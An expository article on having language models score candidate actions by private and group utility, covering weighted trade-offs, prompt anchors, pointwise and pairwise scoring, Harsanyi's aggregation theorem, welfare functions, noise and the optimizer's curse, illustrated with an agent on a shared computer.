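# Scoring candidate actions with language models: private utility, group utility and the wording of the rule

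## How a written rule turns a list of actions into a choice

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes a written request and produces a written answer, which can be a number. Since at least 2023, researchers have had language models rate summaries or pick the better of two replies, and they call a model in this role an LLM judge (LLM is short for large language model). Most LLM judges grade text, but the same technique can also choose actions. A person or a program gives the model a short list of actions a software agent could take next and a written rule such as "rate from 0 to 10 how well this serves the group". The model scores each action, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

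The finite list of actions is the candidate set, and the written instruction is the scoring rule. (In statistics, the term instead means a formula that grades probability forecasts.) An agent that shares a machine or a budget with others can score each action by its private utility and its group utility. Private utility is how good the outcome is for the agent itself, or for the one person it serves. Group utility is how good the outcome is for everyone the action affects, taken together. Theorists have worked out the conditions a model's ratings must meet to count as utilities, but the procedure runs even if the ratings don't meet them.

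### Five steps and an example

1. List the candidates. A person can write the list, or a model can propose it.
2. State each objective in words, with a scale.
3. Have the model give every candidate a private score P and a group score G.
4. Combine the two scores of each candidate a into one value, V(a) = (1 − λ)·P(a) + λ·G(a).
5. Carry out the candidate with the highest V.

The trade-off weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the combined score that comes from group utility. At λ = 0 only the private score counts, and at λ = 1 only the group score does.

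Suppose an agent has to run a long computing job for one user on a machine that ten people share. It has four options. The scores below are invented, but a model could plausibly return them.

| Action | P | G | V | Wins when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the full job now | 9 | 2 | 9 − 7λ | below 1/3 |
| Run half now | 7 | 6 | 7 − λ | between 1/3 and 0.6 |
| Wait until night | 4 | 8 | 4 + 4λ | between 0.6 and 0.75 |
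| Give up the slot | 1 | 9 | 1 + 8λ | above 0.75 |

The choice changes where two actions have equal value. Running the full job and running half of it tie when 9 − 7λ = 7 − λ, which gives λ = 1/3. Running half ties with waiting at λ = 0.6, and waiting ties with giving up the slot at λ = 0.75. A quicker way to find these points is to divide the private points lost by the sum of the private points lost and the group points gained. Going from the full job to half of it loses 2 private points and gains 4 group points, so the switch comes at 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3.

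The choice also depends on which actions are on the list. Without "run half now", the agent switches directly from the full job to waiting at λ = 5/11, or about 0.45. At λ = 0.5, the agent would therefore wait just because the list's author left out that action. An action can also lose at every λ even though no other action beats it on both scores. For example, if waiting had a group score of 7 instead of 8, running half now would have a higher value than waiting up to λ = 2/3, and giving up the slot would from there on.

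Proposing candidate actions and scoring them are separate jobs, and Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used a separate component for each in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*. One language-model component proposed actions that the people in a story could have taken. Another scored each action for goal satisfaction, effort and interpersonal risk, and a formula combined the scores. The researchers were modelling how observers interpret behaviour, so the winning action was never carried out, but the list of possible actions still mattered. Two people who share one burrito seem less intimate if the food truck was about to close and they had no other way to eat.

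The scores do not determine λ. Each move down the table trades private points for group points, so no action is at least as good as all the others on both scores, and an agent that waited for one would never act. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) discusses the same problem in grading text, and describes equal weights as a weighting that the evaluator declares and the original criteria do not imply. Setting λ to 0.5 is the same kind of decision.

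The weighted form is older than language models. An appendix to *Understanding Social Preferences*, an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* about how people divide money in experiments, describes a person's motives as (1 − λ) times their own payoff plus λ times a measure of social welfare. That measure is δ times the lowest payoff in the group plus (1 − δ) times the sum of all payoffs. A formula that combines the members' separate utilities into one group utility is called a welfare function. An operator can score each of the ten users separately and use a welfare function to compute G. If the operator instead asks the model to rate "the group" with a single number, the model combines the users' utilities in its own unstated way.

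In the economists' version, social welfare includes the person's own payoff. When δ = 0, that payoff has a weight of 1 whatever λ is, and everyone else's payoff has a weight of λ. So λ = 1 describes someone who gives their own payoff the same weight as anyone else's, rather than no weight.

Raising λ makes things better for the group when there is a single agent with accurate scores, but it may not when there are several agents. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) studies the same mixture, which it traces to a suggestion Ledyard made in 1997, in games where players compete for shared roads or machines. It compares the total cost of the worst arrangement that no player wants to leave with the lowest possible total cost. When each player is large enough to slow the others down and costs rise linearly, the limit on that ratio goes up from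 2.5 with selfish players to 3 with wholly altruistic ones. This is because altruistic players are less willing to make moves that would hurt others, so more bad arrangements stay in place. When each player is negligibly small, altruism helps, and the ratio falls from 4/3 to 1.

### The two prompts

For the private score, the operator of the shared machine might send the model this:

> An agent runs computing jobs for one user, Dana, on a machine that ten people share. Rate from 0 to 10 how good the outcome will be for Dana over the next 24 hours if the agent takes the action below. Ignore the effect on the other nine people.
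>
> 0 = Dana gets no result at all.
> 5 = Dana gets the full result, but about twelve hours late.
> 10 = Dana gets the full result without delay.
>
> Action: wait until night and run the job then.
>
> Answer with one whole number.

And for the group score:

> An agent runs computing jobs for one user, Dana, on a machine that ten people share. Rate from 0 to 10 how good the outcome of the agent's possible action below would be over the next 24 hours for all ten people together, including Dana. Count each person equally.
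>
> 0 = Nobody gets any work done.
> 5 = About half of the ten people get their work done on time.
> 10 = All ten people get their work done on time.
>
> Action: wait until night and run the job then.
>
> Answer with one whole number.

The descriptions beside the numbers are called anchors, and prompts differ in how many they supply. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023), an early test of LLM judges, used a scale from 0 to 100 and described only the two endpoints. The grading prompt in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) has a sentence describing each score from 0 to 4.

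Small phrases in the two prompts make a good deal of difference to what the model is asked to score. "Over the next 24 hours" leaves out a user who needs the machine next week. "Dana included" determines whether her interest counts once or twice in V. The group anchors count people who finish on time, so a ten-minute delay counts the same as a ten-hour one. Experiments are needed to measure how much a model's scores change when such phrases are changed.

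### Ways of asking, and what they cost

Both prompts use pointwise scoring, which rates one candidate at a time. This takes one model call per candidate for each objective, so four actions and two objectives take eight calls. Adding a candidate doesn't change the existing scores. But a 7 in one call has to mean the same as a 7 in another. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) consider this very hard to achieve across prompts. They didn't need it for ranking search results, where only the order matters. Pointwise scoring also doesn't account for how the candidates relate to each other. *RLPO* (2026), a paper on ranking reviews, gives the example of near-duplicates that are all ranked at the top.

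A rubric is a scoring rule that lists criteria and describes what each score means. For group utility, the criteria might be how many people finish on time, how long the others wait, and how likely the machine is to crash. One call can score a candidate on all the criteria, or each criterion can have its own call, which makes k·n calls for k criteria and n candidates. Somebody then has to weight the criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) argues against weighting them equally, because some concern minor points and several may describe the same property, so a worse answer can get the higher total.

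A ranking prompt gives the model the whole candidate set to put in order, so a list that fits into one prompt needs only one call per objective. When Qin and colleagues tried this with an open model of 20 billion parameters, very few of the outputs were usable. Typical failures in such rankings were missing or repeated items, refusals, and orders that changed when the input order did. Those were 2023 models ranking long lists of documents, and ranking four short actions is easier. But *ListK* (2026) still describes general-purpose models as poor at ranking whole lists and prone to letting the input order affect the ranking. A partial remedy, used in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023), is to shuffle the list and ask several times.

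A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two candidates is better, or by how much. A list of n candidates contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Qin and colleagues give the model each pair twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the two answers disagree. That takes n(n − 1) calls, or 12 for the four actions. A candidate earns one point for each win and half a point for each tie. Sorting algorithms reduce the number of comparisons to an amount proportional to n log n. If only the best candidate matters, one pass through the list is enough, in which the winner of each comparison is compared with the next candidate.

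Comparisons can also produce a rating. In *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025), the model compares each text with five reference texts, each representing a different score. For each comparison it outputs "worse", "better" or "similar", and the rating is a weighted average of the five reference scores.

A program can also read a score from a model in more than one way. Before a model writes "8", it has assigned a probability to every score it could give. A program with access to those probabilities can use the average, the sum of s·p(s) over all scores s, instead of the most likely score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this as part of G-Eval, a method for grading text. Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.5 on a group score of 8 for waiting, 0.3 on 7 and 0.2 on 6. The most likely score is 8 and the average is 7.3. If 7.3 replaces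 8 and the other scores in the table stay the same, waiting no longer wins at any λ.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the average score with using the likeliest one, across four models and two collections of text pairs in which people had marked the better text. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On one collection, with pointwise scores from 1 to 9 and no written reasoning before the score, it raised the accuracy of GPT-4o from 84 to 88 percent and that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 72 to 79 percent. Ties explain part of the gain, since the likeliest scores were equal in 17 percent of pairs for GPT-4o and 35 percent for the Llama model. When the models reasoned in writing first, their probabilities were concentrated on fewer scores and the average helped less. These are older models that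 graded text, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current model that picks actions. Ties are still a problem when scoring actions, though, because several candidates will often get the same whole-number score, and the code then needs a rule for choosing between them.

A program can read the probabilities without making extra calls. If a provider withholds them, the program can estimate them by asking repeatedly; the users of the 0-to-4 prompt ran it 20 times. Averaging the answers reduces noise, the part of the error that varies between calls, but it doesn't remove systematic error, such as a model's tendency to overrate waiting on every call.

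| Way of asking | What comes back | Calls per objective, n candidates | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score | a number for each | n | 4 |
| Rubric, k criteria asked separately | k numbers for each | k·n | 4k |
| Ranking in one prompt | an order | 1 | 1 |
| Every pair, both orders | wins and ties | n(n − 1) | 12 |
| One pass of pairs, both orders | the best candidate | 2(n − 1) | 6 |
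| Five reference examples | a number for each | 5n | 20 |
| Average over probabilities | a finer number for each | n | 4 |
| Average over 20 repeated calls | a finer number for each | 20n | 80 |

### Ordinal and cardinal scores

Rankings and simple comparisons are ordinal, which means they give the order of the candidates but not how far apart they are. The formula for V weighs private points lost against group points gained, so it needs cardinal scores, which also measure the size of each gap.

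In the shared computer example, suppose the model compares every pair of actions correctly. Counting wins gives the four actions private scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and group scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With these scores in the formula, all four actions tie at λ = 0.5. The agent runs the full job below that value and gives up its slot above it, so the two compromises never win outright. Although every comparison is correct, the scores no longer show that running half the job is only slightly worse for Dana and much better for the others.

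Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved a related result about training language models. If a training method learns only which of two responses is better, it cannot always find the model that its developer would prefer overall. In their example, one model wins on two prompts out of three through improvements worth 0.2 each, while its rival wins on the third by correcting a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. The theorem does not apply directly to the formula for V, because they weigh prompts against each other and the formula weighs objectives. But in both cases, the wins don't show how much each difference matters.

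Asking for a number does not guarantee that it measures how much better one action is than another. Whitfill and Slocum remark that a response rated 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as one rated 1, and they had people state how much they would pay for an improvement instead. In the shared-computer example, lowering the private score for running half now from 7 to 5 would leave the order of the actions unchanged, but at λ = 0.5 the agent would wait until night.

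Another approach derives utilities from rankings. In *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a user supplies a goal in words, a list of actions and some background. The model names the unknown facts that bear on the goal and estimates how likely each possibility is. It then ranks combinations of an action and a possible state of the world. A statistical method called Bradley–Terry fits a utility to these rankings, and the program returns the action with the highest expected utility. Bradley–Terry infers how much better one option is from how regularly it wins. Whitfill and Slocum object to this inference because correcting a spelling mistake and correcting harmful medical advice may both win almost every time, and the method would then treat them as equally important.

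A model is self-consistent if one utility function can reproduce all of its scores and comparisons. Asking the model to both score and compare the same candidates can check this. If it scores waiting at 8 for the group and running half now at 6, but picks running half now in a direct comparison, no single utility function can reproduce both answers.

### Who takes the maximum

The last step needs no language model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, built a controller for an agent that answers questions with the help of a search tool, and left the choice to ordinary code. At each step the agent can respond, retrieve a document, call a tool, verify its work or stop. Each option receives a utility:

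U = gain − λ₁·(step cost) − λ₂·(uncertainty) − λ₃·(redundancy)

These three weights set the strength of penalties. They do not divide a score between an agent and a group, and the controller's decisions involve no group. The language model estimates the gain and the uncertainty. The program then clips the estimates to the range from 0 to 1, so that no extreme value determines the choice, and picks the option with the largest U. An operator can check afterwards which term determined a decision.

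The scores made the agent easier to inspect but did not improve its performance. On 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires evidence from more than one document, the controller reached an F1 of 0.236 (F1 measures the overlap between the given answer and the correct one) and used 1,294 tokens, the word pieces in which providers measure text. ReAct, an older method in which the model decides freely when to look something up, reached 0.266 with 547 tokens. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report a 10.6 percent reduction in tokens relative to a version of their own controller without the check for actions that repeat earlier ones in different words. They present the controller as a way to inspect and adjust an agent, and do not claim that it is the most accurate.

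Other systems let a model make the final choice. In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) have one model propose up to four actions in a negotiation or a conversation. A second model predicts how the other people may respond to each action and how likely each response is. In their example, a seller who expects the buyer to accept any offer asks for $90. But if the buyer has a 60 percent chance of accepting $90 and a 90 percent chance of accepting $80, the offers are worth $54 and $72 on average. The program computes a combined utility for each action and discards those that do too badly on a constraint or that another action beats. The first model is then given the numbers and picks one of the remaining actions, but it doesn't have to pick the one with the highest utility.

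When code picks the action with the highest score, anyone can calculate which change in a score would have changed the action. If a model makes the final choice instead, the scores only inform the decision, so rewording the prompt could change the action even when every score stays the same.

### Three questions about a score

This procedure can produce a bad choice even when the arithmetic is correct. The model may not have applied the rule, the score may not have reflected the real outcome, or the rule may not have stated what its author wants. Checking for each of these causes requires different evidence.

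If a model gives the full job a high group score because the job sounds important to Dana, it has not applied the group rule. A careful reader can see this from the prompt and the score before anyone runs anything.

Now suppose the model follows the rule and gives waiting an 8, but the machine makes its backups at night and the job delays them. The prediction was wrong, and only a record of what happened afterwards will show that. In the tool-use controller, Liu, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.148 between the model's estimates of gain and the F1 of the final answer, and of 0.013 for its estimates of uncertainty, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations may be weak partly because they compare an estimate about a single step with the result for a whole question.

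A model can also apply the rule and predict the outcome correctly but still choose an action that nobody wanted. The group prompt counts each person equally. If one of the ten has a deadline this afternoon and the others could wait a week, the operator probably cares more about that person than the prompt allows for. Somebody has to ask the operator, because the rule defines success as on-time work, and so measuring on-time work can't reveal the mistake.

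*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) classifies such failures in text grading, using 42 pairs of responses that two rubric-based systems both misjudged. In 19 pairs, the judge had a suitable criterion but could not apply it reliably, for instance when it had to check that a response started with a verb or do a calculation with several steps. In 18, the human preference was a matter of taste that no criterion captured. The other 5 looked like mistakes in the human labels. A more capable judge might well get the 19 right, but it would not help with the 18 until someone wrote the preference down.

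## What theory requires of a score that stands for utility

The formula for V needs cardinal scores, because it weighs private points lost against group points gained. If the group score adds up different people's utilities, those utilities also need a common unit. Economists and philosophers worked out these conditions for human preferences, but the conditions apply to any numbers used as utilities.

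### From an order to a scale

Preferences must be complete and transitive to form an order. Completeness means that of any two actions, one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means, for example, that if waiting is better than running half the job, and running half is better than running all of it, then waiting is better than running all of it. With a finite set of candidate actions, anyone can represent such preferences by giving better actions higher numbers. In *Utility Engineering*, a study of language models' preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) note that these numbers are unique only up to a monotonic transformation, so the scores 9, 7, 4 and 1 represent the same order as 100, 3, 2 and 0.

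Pointwise scores always give a complete and transitive ranking, because numbers have an order, so they are not evidence that the model's preferences are consistent. Pairwise comparisons are a better test because they can reveal cycles. For example, a model can prefer waiting to doing half the job, half the job to the full job, and the full job to waiting. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Mazeika and colleagues rarely found such cycles in the largest models they tested.

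To get meaningful gaps, the theory adds two more conditions, both about gambles, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) state in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Independence means that if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. These four conditions are often called the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, after the pair who first proved such a result in 1944. The economist John Harsanyi used a slightly different list in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He regarded a condition close to independence as the one that turns an order into a cardinal scale.

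In the shared-computer example, Dana's best outcome is running the full job now and her worst is giving up the slot, so we can set their utilities to 1 and 0. To place "half now" between them, we can offer her a choice between half the job for certain and a gamble that gives her the full job with probability p and no slot otherwise. The utility of half the job is the p at which she is indifferent. Her private scores were 9 for the full job, 7 for half, 4 for waiting and 1 for giving up the slot, which puts half the job three quarters of the way from worst to best. If those scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, she should be indifferent at p = 0.75 for half the job and p = 0.375 for waiting, which an operator could check by asking her.

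The axioms leave the zero point and the unit open, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u is a correct utility function, so is a·u + b for any positive a. But the relative sizes of the gaps between scores are fixed. Dana scores waiting at 4, half the job at 7 and the full job at 9, so the gaps are 3 and 2. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, shows what comparing gaps means in behaviour. Dana should prefer half the job for certain to a coin toss between the full job and waiting, because 7 is more than 6.5, the average of 9 and 4.

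Actions usually have uncertain outcomes, so an action's score should be the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Dana's score of 4 for waiting fits the anchors if the night run has an 80 percent chance of delivering the full result twelve hours late (a 5) and a 20 percent chance of delivering nothing (a 0). A model that rated only the most likely outcome would score waiting at 5, and the agent would then start to prefer waiting over half the job at λ = 0.5 instead of 0.6.

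### Changes of scale

If an agent has only one objective, any increasing transformation of its scores, such as squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms, leaves the same action with the highest score. If the program adds the scores for two objectives, transforming either set of scores first can change which action wins.

Suppose a model keeps the group order right but avoids the ends of the scale, so that each group score is only half as far from 5 as it should be. At λ = 0.4, this happens:

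| Action | P | G | V | Compressed G | V with compressed G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the full job now | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.5 | **6.8** |
| Run half now | 7 | 6 | **6.6** | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Wait until night | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Give up the slot | 1 | 9 | 4.2 | 7 | 3.4 |

The agent now runs the full job instead of half of it. Since the new score is G/2 + 2.5, the compressed scores would work as well as the originals for a decision about the group alone, even one that involved gambles. But a group point now stands for twice as much benefit as before and still has the same weight, λ. This has the same effect as lowering λ from 0.4 to 0.25 with the original scores. The operator would have to raise λ to 4/7, or about 0.57, to restore the original trade-off.

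Multiplying both sets of scores by the same positive number doesn't change which candidate has the highest weighted sum, V. Neither does adding one constant to all the private scores and another to all the group scores, because every candidate's V changes by the same amount. Any other change to the scores can alter the trade-off. A value of λ therefore only has meaning for the two scales it was chosen for, and an operator who rewrites the group anchors may need a new λ.

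A repair that stretches each objective's scores so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1 makes the trade-off depend on the candidate set. At λ = 0.35, running half the job wins when all four actions are on the list. Deleting "give up the slot", which was losing anyway, changes the stretched private scores, and running the full job wins instead. With the original scores, the deletion has no effect.

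### Adding up different people

So far G has been a single number. If an operator instead scores each of the ten users and adds up the scores, the users' scales also have to be comparable with each other. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't make them comparable, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. In a note to the 1955 article, Harsanyi points out that this is true even for two people with identical preferences about gambles. If the program doubles one user's scores, they still represent that user's preferences correctly, but the user counts twice as much in the sum.

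Harsanyi distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as whether Dana is better off than another user, from comparisons of differences, such as whether Dana would gain more from an extra hour than the other user would. A sum of utilities requires comparable differences, but people's scales don't need a comparable zero. The philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle judges an arrangement by its worst-off member, so it requires comparable levels.

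Many economists and philosophers have held that nobody can make either comparison meaningfully, since people have direct access only to their own minds. Harsanyi thinks they exaggerated the problem. If people's genes, upbringing and experience cause their differences in taste, then one function could in principle give the utility of any position for a person with any set of characteristics. People deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket use a rough estimate of that function. He accepts that the estimate will sometimes be wrong, especially for people from a very different background, but holds that it is still meaningful. A language model that rates an outcome for each of ten described users makes the same kind of estimate, with the same risks.

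Anchors can also make different users' scores comparable, but only through a convention that the operator adopts, and it may be a bad one. If 10 means "full result without delay" for every user, then a student's practice run and a hospital's overdue analysis both range from 0 to 10, and adding the scores gives them equal weight.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Even if utilities can be compared between people, it isn't obvious that a group's utility should be their sum. By the 1950s, some economists left the form open and required only that group welfare rise when one person gains and nobody loses. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 gives a reason for adding individual utilities.

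Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three conditions:

1. The ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. The overall ranking, by how good they are for the group, satisfies them too.
3. If a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the Pareto condition.)

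It follows that a weighted sum of the individual utilities represents the overall ranking. Mongin (1994) writes the result as u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b, where uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ that person's weight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two users of the shared machine, Dana and Eli, that needs little mathematics. Group utility is set at 0 when neither gets a result. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get their results or neither does. In the second, the toss decides which one of them gets a result. Each user has a 50 percent chance of a result in either gamble, so the two gambles are equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto condition, for the group. The group's utility for a gamble is the average over its outcomes, so half the value of "both" equals half the value of "only Dana" plus half the value of "only Eli". The value of "both" is therefore the sum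 of the other two. When Eli's outcome stays the same, the group must rank gambles as Dana does, so the value of "only Dana" is proportional to her own utility. The same goes for Eli.

The proof assumes that outcomes for different people can occur in any combination, which may not hold on a real machine. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that other proofs do not need this assumption.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Equal weights require another premise, such as that an outcome stays equally good when two people swap levels of well-being. The formula for V is itself a weighted sum of the ten users' utilities, Dana's included. Its weights depend on whether the operator meant G to be the average of those utilities or their sum, which the word "group" does not specify. At λ = 0.4, if G is the average, Dana's weight is 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 and each of the others has 0.04, a ratio of 16 to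 1. If G is the sum, the ratio is 2.5 to 1.

The main objection to the theorem is that the utilities it adds up may not measure well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi had proved a result about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe preferences between gambles, whereas utilitarianism is about the sum of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with two people. In the first outcome, both have 5 units of well-being; in the second, one has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is equal, but if each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the first outcome and 3.2 in the second. A group that maximizes the sum of utilities then prefers the equal outcome, and it still satisfies every condition of the theorem.

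Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" had no settled scale for the size of differences. She compares it to calling one box twice as big as another without saying whether "big" means length, area or volume. On this view, Harsanyi proposed one reasonable way to make the word precise, and there was no other exact quantity for him to confuse with utility. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) start from an independent utilitarian ranking of riskless options, based on the sum of utilities, and prove that any observer who meets the theorem's conditions must use a weighted variant of that sum. This ties the theorem more closely to utilitarianism but leaves the weights open.

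Critics also question the conditions themselves. Suppose the machine has one free slot and two users would benefit equally from it. If giving the slot to either user is equally good for the group, a group ranking that satisfies expected utility places tossing a coin no higher than giving the slot to Dana. Many people would think the coin toss fairer. Greaves also cites the objection to the Pareto condition that people's factual beliefs, such as whether the night backup will delay a job, deserve less deference than their tastes, on which they may be the authorities.

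The Sen–Weymark objection matters for scores from a language model even if Greaves is right. The spacing of a 0-to-10 rating comes from its anchors and the model's tendencies, not from choices between gambles. Harsanyi's theorem therefore does not support adding such ratings across people unless someone has checked that they behave like expected utilities.

### Sum, minimum or product

Suppose one action gives three users utilities of 9, 8 and 1, and another gives all three a 5. Three common welfare functions disagree about which is better:

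| Welfare function | (9, 8, 1) | (5, 5, 5) | Better action | Changes of scale that never alter the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 15 | first | one positive factor for everyone, and a separate constant for each person |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | second | any increasing transformation, if it is the same for everyone |
| Product | 72 | 125 | second | a separate positive factor for each person, but no constants |

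The last column matters in practice because the product depends on where zero is. If everyone's utility were 3 points higher under both actions, the products would be 528 and 512, and the first action would be chosen. An operator who multiplies ratings therefore needs a zero with a defined meaning, such as "no better than having no access to the machine". The minimum has a different weakness, which is that one person can determine every decision if a model underrates that person's utility by several points in every outcome.

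A single score for "group benefit" leaves the choice of welfare function to the model and doesn't reveal which one it used. A group score of 6 for the first action and 5 for the second would fit an average. The reverse would fit a concern for the worst-off person, a product of individual utilities, or a careless reading of the prompt. Telling the model to "count each person equally" doesn't help much, because the sum, the minimum and the product all treat people alike. Asking it to rate the average benefit, or the benefit to whoever does worst, would be more precise. Scoring each person separately takes more model calls, but it makes the welfare function explicit.

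### Noise

Even a rule that is right in theory has to work with imperfect scores. In the example at λ = 0.4, half the job beats the full job by 6.6 to 6.2. Suppose those are the true values and each measured V has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. (An error of about 1.4 points in each private and group score would produce this.) The difference between two measured values then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The probability that the worse action gets the higher score is

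Φ(−0.4/√2) ≈ Φ(−0.28) ≈ 0.39,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. So the agent picks the worse of the two about 39 percent of the time, not much better than tossing a coin. If the program averages nine calls for each score, the errors become a third as large, and the probability falls to Φ(−0.85), or about 20 percent. Getting it below 5 percent would take 34 calls.

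Mazeika and colleagues use the same formula in reverse. They estimate the utilities that best explain how often a model picks each option in repeated comparisons.

Because the two actions are nearly equal, these mistakes are common, but the agent loses little from each one. With one call per score, it loses 0.39 × 0.4, or about 0.16 points, on average. Whether it is worth making 34 calls to avoid most of that loss depends on how much a point is worth.

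### Why the winner's score is too high

The highest score also tends to be too high, even if no single score is biased, because the winning option is more likely than the others to have had a positive error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, quoted in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

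The more candidates there are, the more the winner's score overstates its value. For equally good candidates, the winner's score is too high by about 0.56 standard deviations with two candidates, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. An agent that proposes ten actions instead of two will therefore seem to have found a plan almost a full standard deviation better, even if the plan is no better. The effect is smaller if the true values differ, because the best candidate then often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler confirm this smaller effect in a 2007 correction to their figures.

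Their remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest version, the program moves each score toward the value it would have expected before asking:

adjusted score = m + k·(score − m), with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here m is the expected value of a typical action, τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is that of the errors. If m and k are the same for every candidate, the adjustment corrects the winner's score without changing which action wins. The correction still matters if the agent acts only when the score is above a threshold.

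The adjustment can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. With m = 5 and τ = 1, a familiar action with a score of 7 and an error of 0.5 has an adjusted score of 6.6. An unusual action with a score of 8 and an error of 1.5 has an adjusted score of 5.9, so the familiar action ranks higher.

By the same reasoning, if the group scores are half noise, so that σ equals τ, then k is 1/2 and the program should halve their distance from the mean. If the private scores are accurate and need no adjustment, running the full job is the better choice at λ = 0.4. An operator who sees compressed group scores therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the model has distorted the scale or has sensibly allowed for its own uncertainty.

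### Errors that every call repeats

If each score is the true value plus a systematic error b and a random error with standard deviation σ, averaging n independent calls reduces the standard deviation of the random error to σ/√n but does not change b.

If b is equal for all candidates, it raises every V by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged, but differences in b can change the ranking. Suppose the model overrates the full job by 0.6 on every call, perhaps because full jobs sound more productive. The full job then scores 6.8 on average, against 6.6 for half of it. With one call per score and random errors of 1, the agent picks the worse action 56 percent of the time. Averaging more calls reduces the random errors but not the bias, so this rises to 66 percent with nine calls and 92 percent with a hundred.

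Close agreement between repeated calls therefore shows only that there is little noise. Finding a systematic error requires changing something the calls have in common, such as the wording or the model, or comparing the scores with what happened.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Each welfare function above applies to an agent that asks what its own action will do to the group, given what the others do. In two other accounts of group-minded choice, the agent asks a different question.

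In team reasoning, an agent asks "what should we do?", works out the best joint plan and then does its own part. The game Hi-Lo shows the difference. Suppose two agents each choose between a fast queue and a slow one, and their shared job runs only if they choose the same queue. Each gets 2 points if both choose the fast queue, 1 if both choose the slow one and 0 if they choose differently. An agent that expects the other to use the slow queue does best by using it too. This is true at every λ, however much the agent cares about the group, because the slow queue is then better for both of them. Two agents that reason as a team both choose the fast queue, because that is the best joint plan.

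The second account asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, writes the utility of such a "Kantian" agent as its payoff when all the others copy its action, whatever they actually do. *Homo moralis*, a model by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, is a compromise between this and self-interest. For two players it is usually written as

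u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x),

where x is the agent's own action, y is the other player's, π is the agent's material payoff and κ runs from 0 to 1. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) use this kind of utility as a training target in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*.

κ does not weight anyone else's welfare, although the formula looks like the one for V. In Hi-Lo, if the other agent picks the slow queue, the slow queue has a utility of 1 and the fast one 2κ. When κ is above 1/2, the agent picks the fast queue. If the other agent does use the slow one, both get nothing.

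Critics object to acting as if one's choice could determine what others do, which Jon Elster, cited by Istrate, sees as a form of magical thinking. Istrate answers that people do reason this way, and that the consequences are worth understanding. The reasoning may be more justified for software agents than for people, since identical copies of a program with identical inputs often make the same choice. But it also has practical difficulties. For example, if two joint plans are equally good and ten agents each pick one at random, the chance that all ten pick the same plan is 1 in 512.

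On the shared machine, the two questions can have opposite answers. If one agent waits until night, the other nine people benefit, and a group score of 8 is reasonable. If all ten agents wait, the machine is idle all day and overloaded at night. If there is only one night slot, neither "everyone claims it" nor "nobody claims it" works well. The best common rule is for each agent to claim the slot with probability 1/10, so that exactly one agent claims it about 39 percent of the time. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action from a list can find this rule only if the list includes the random option.

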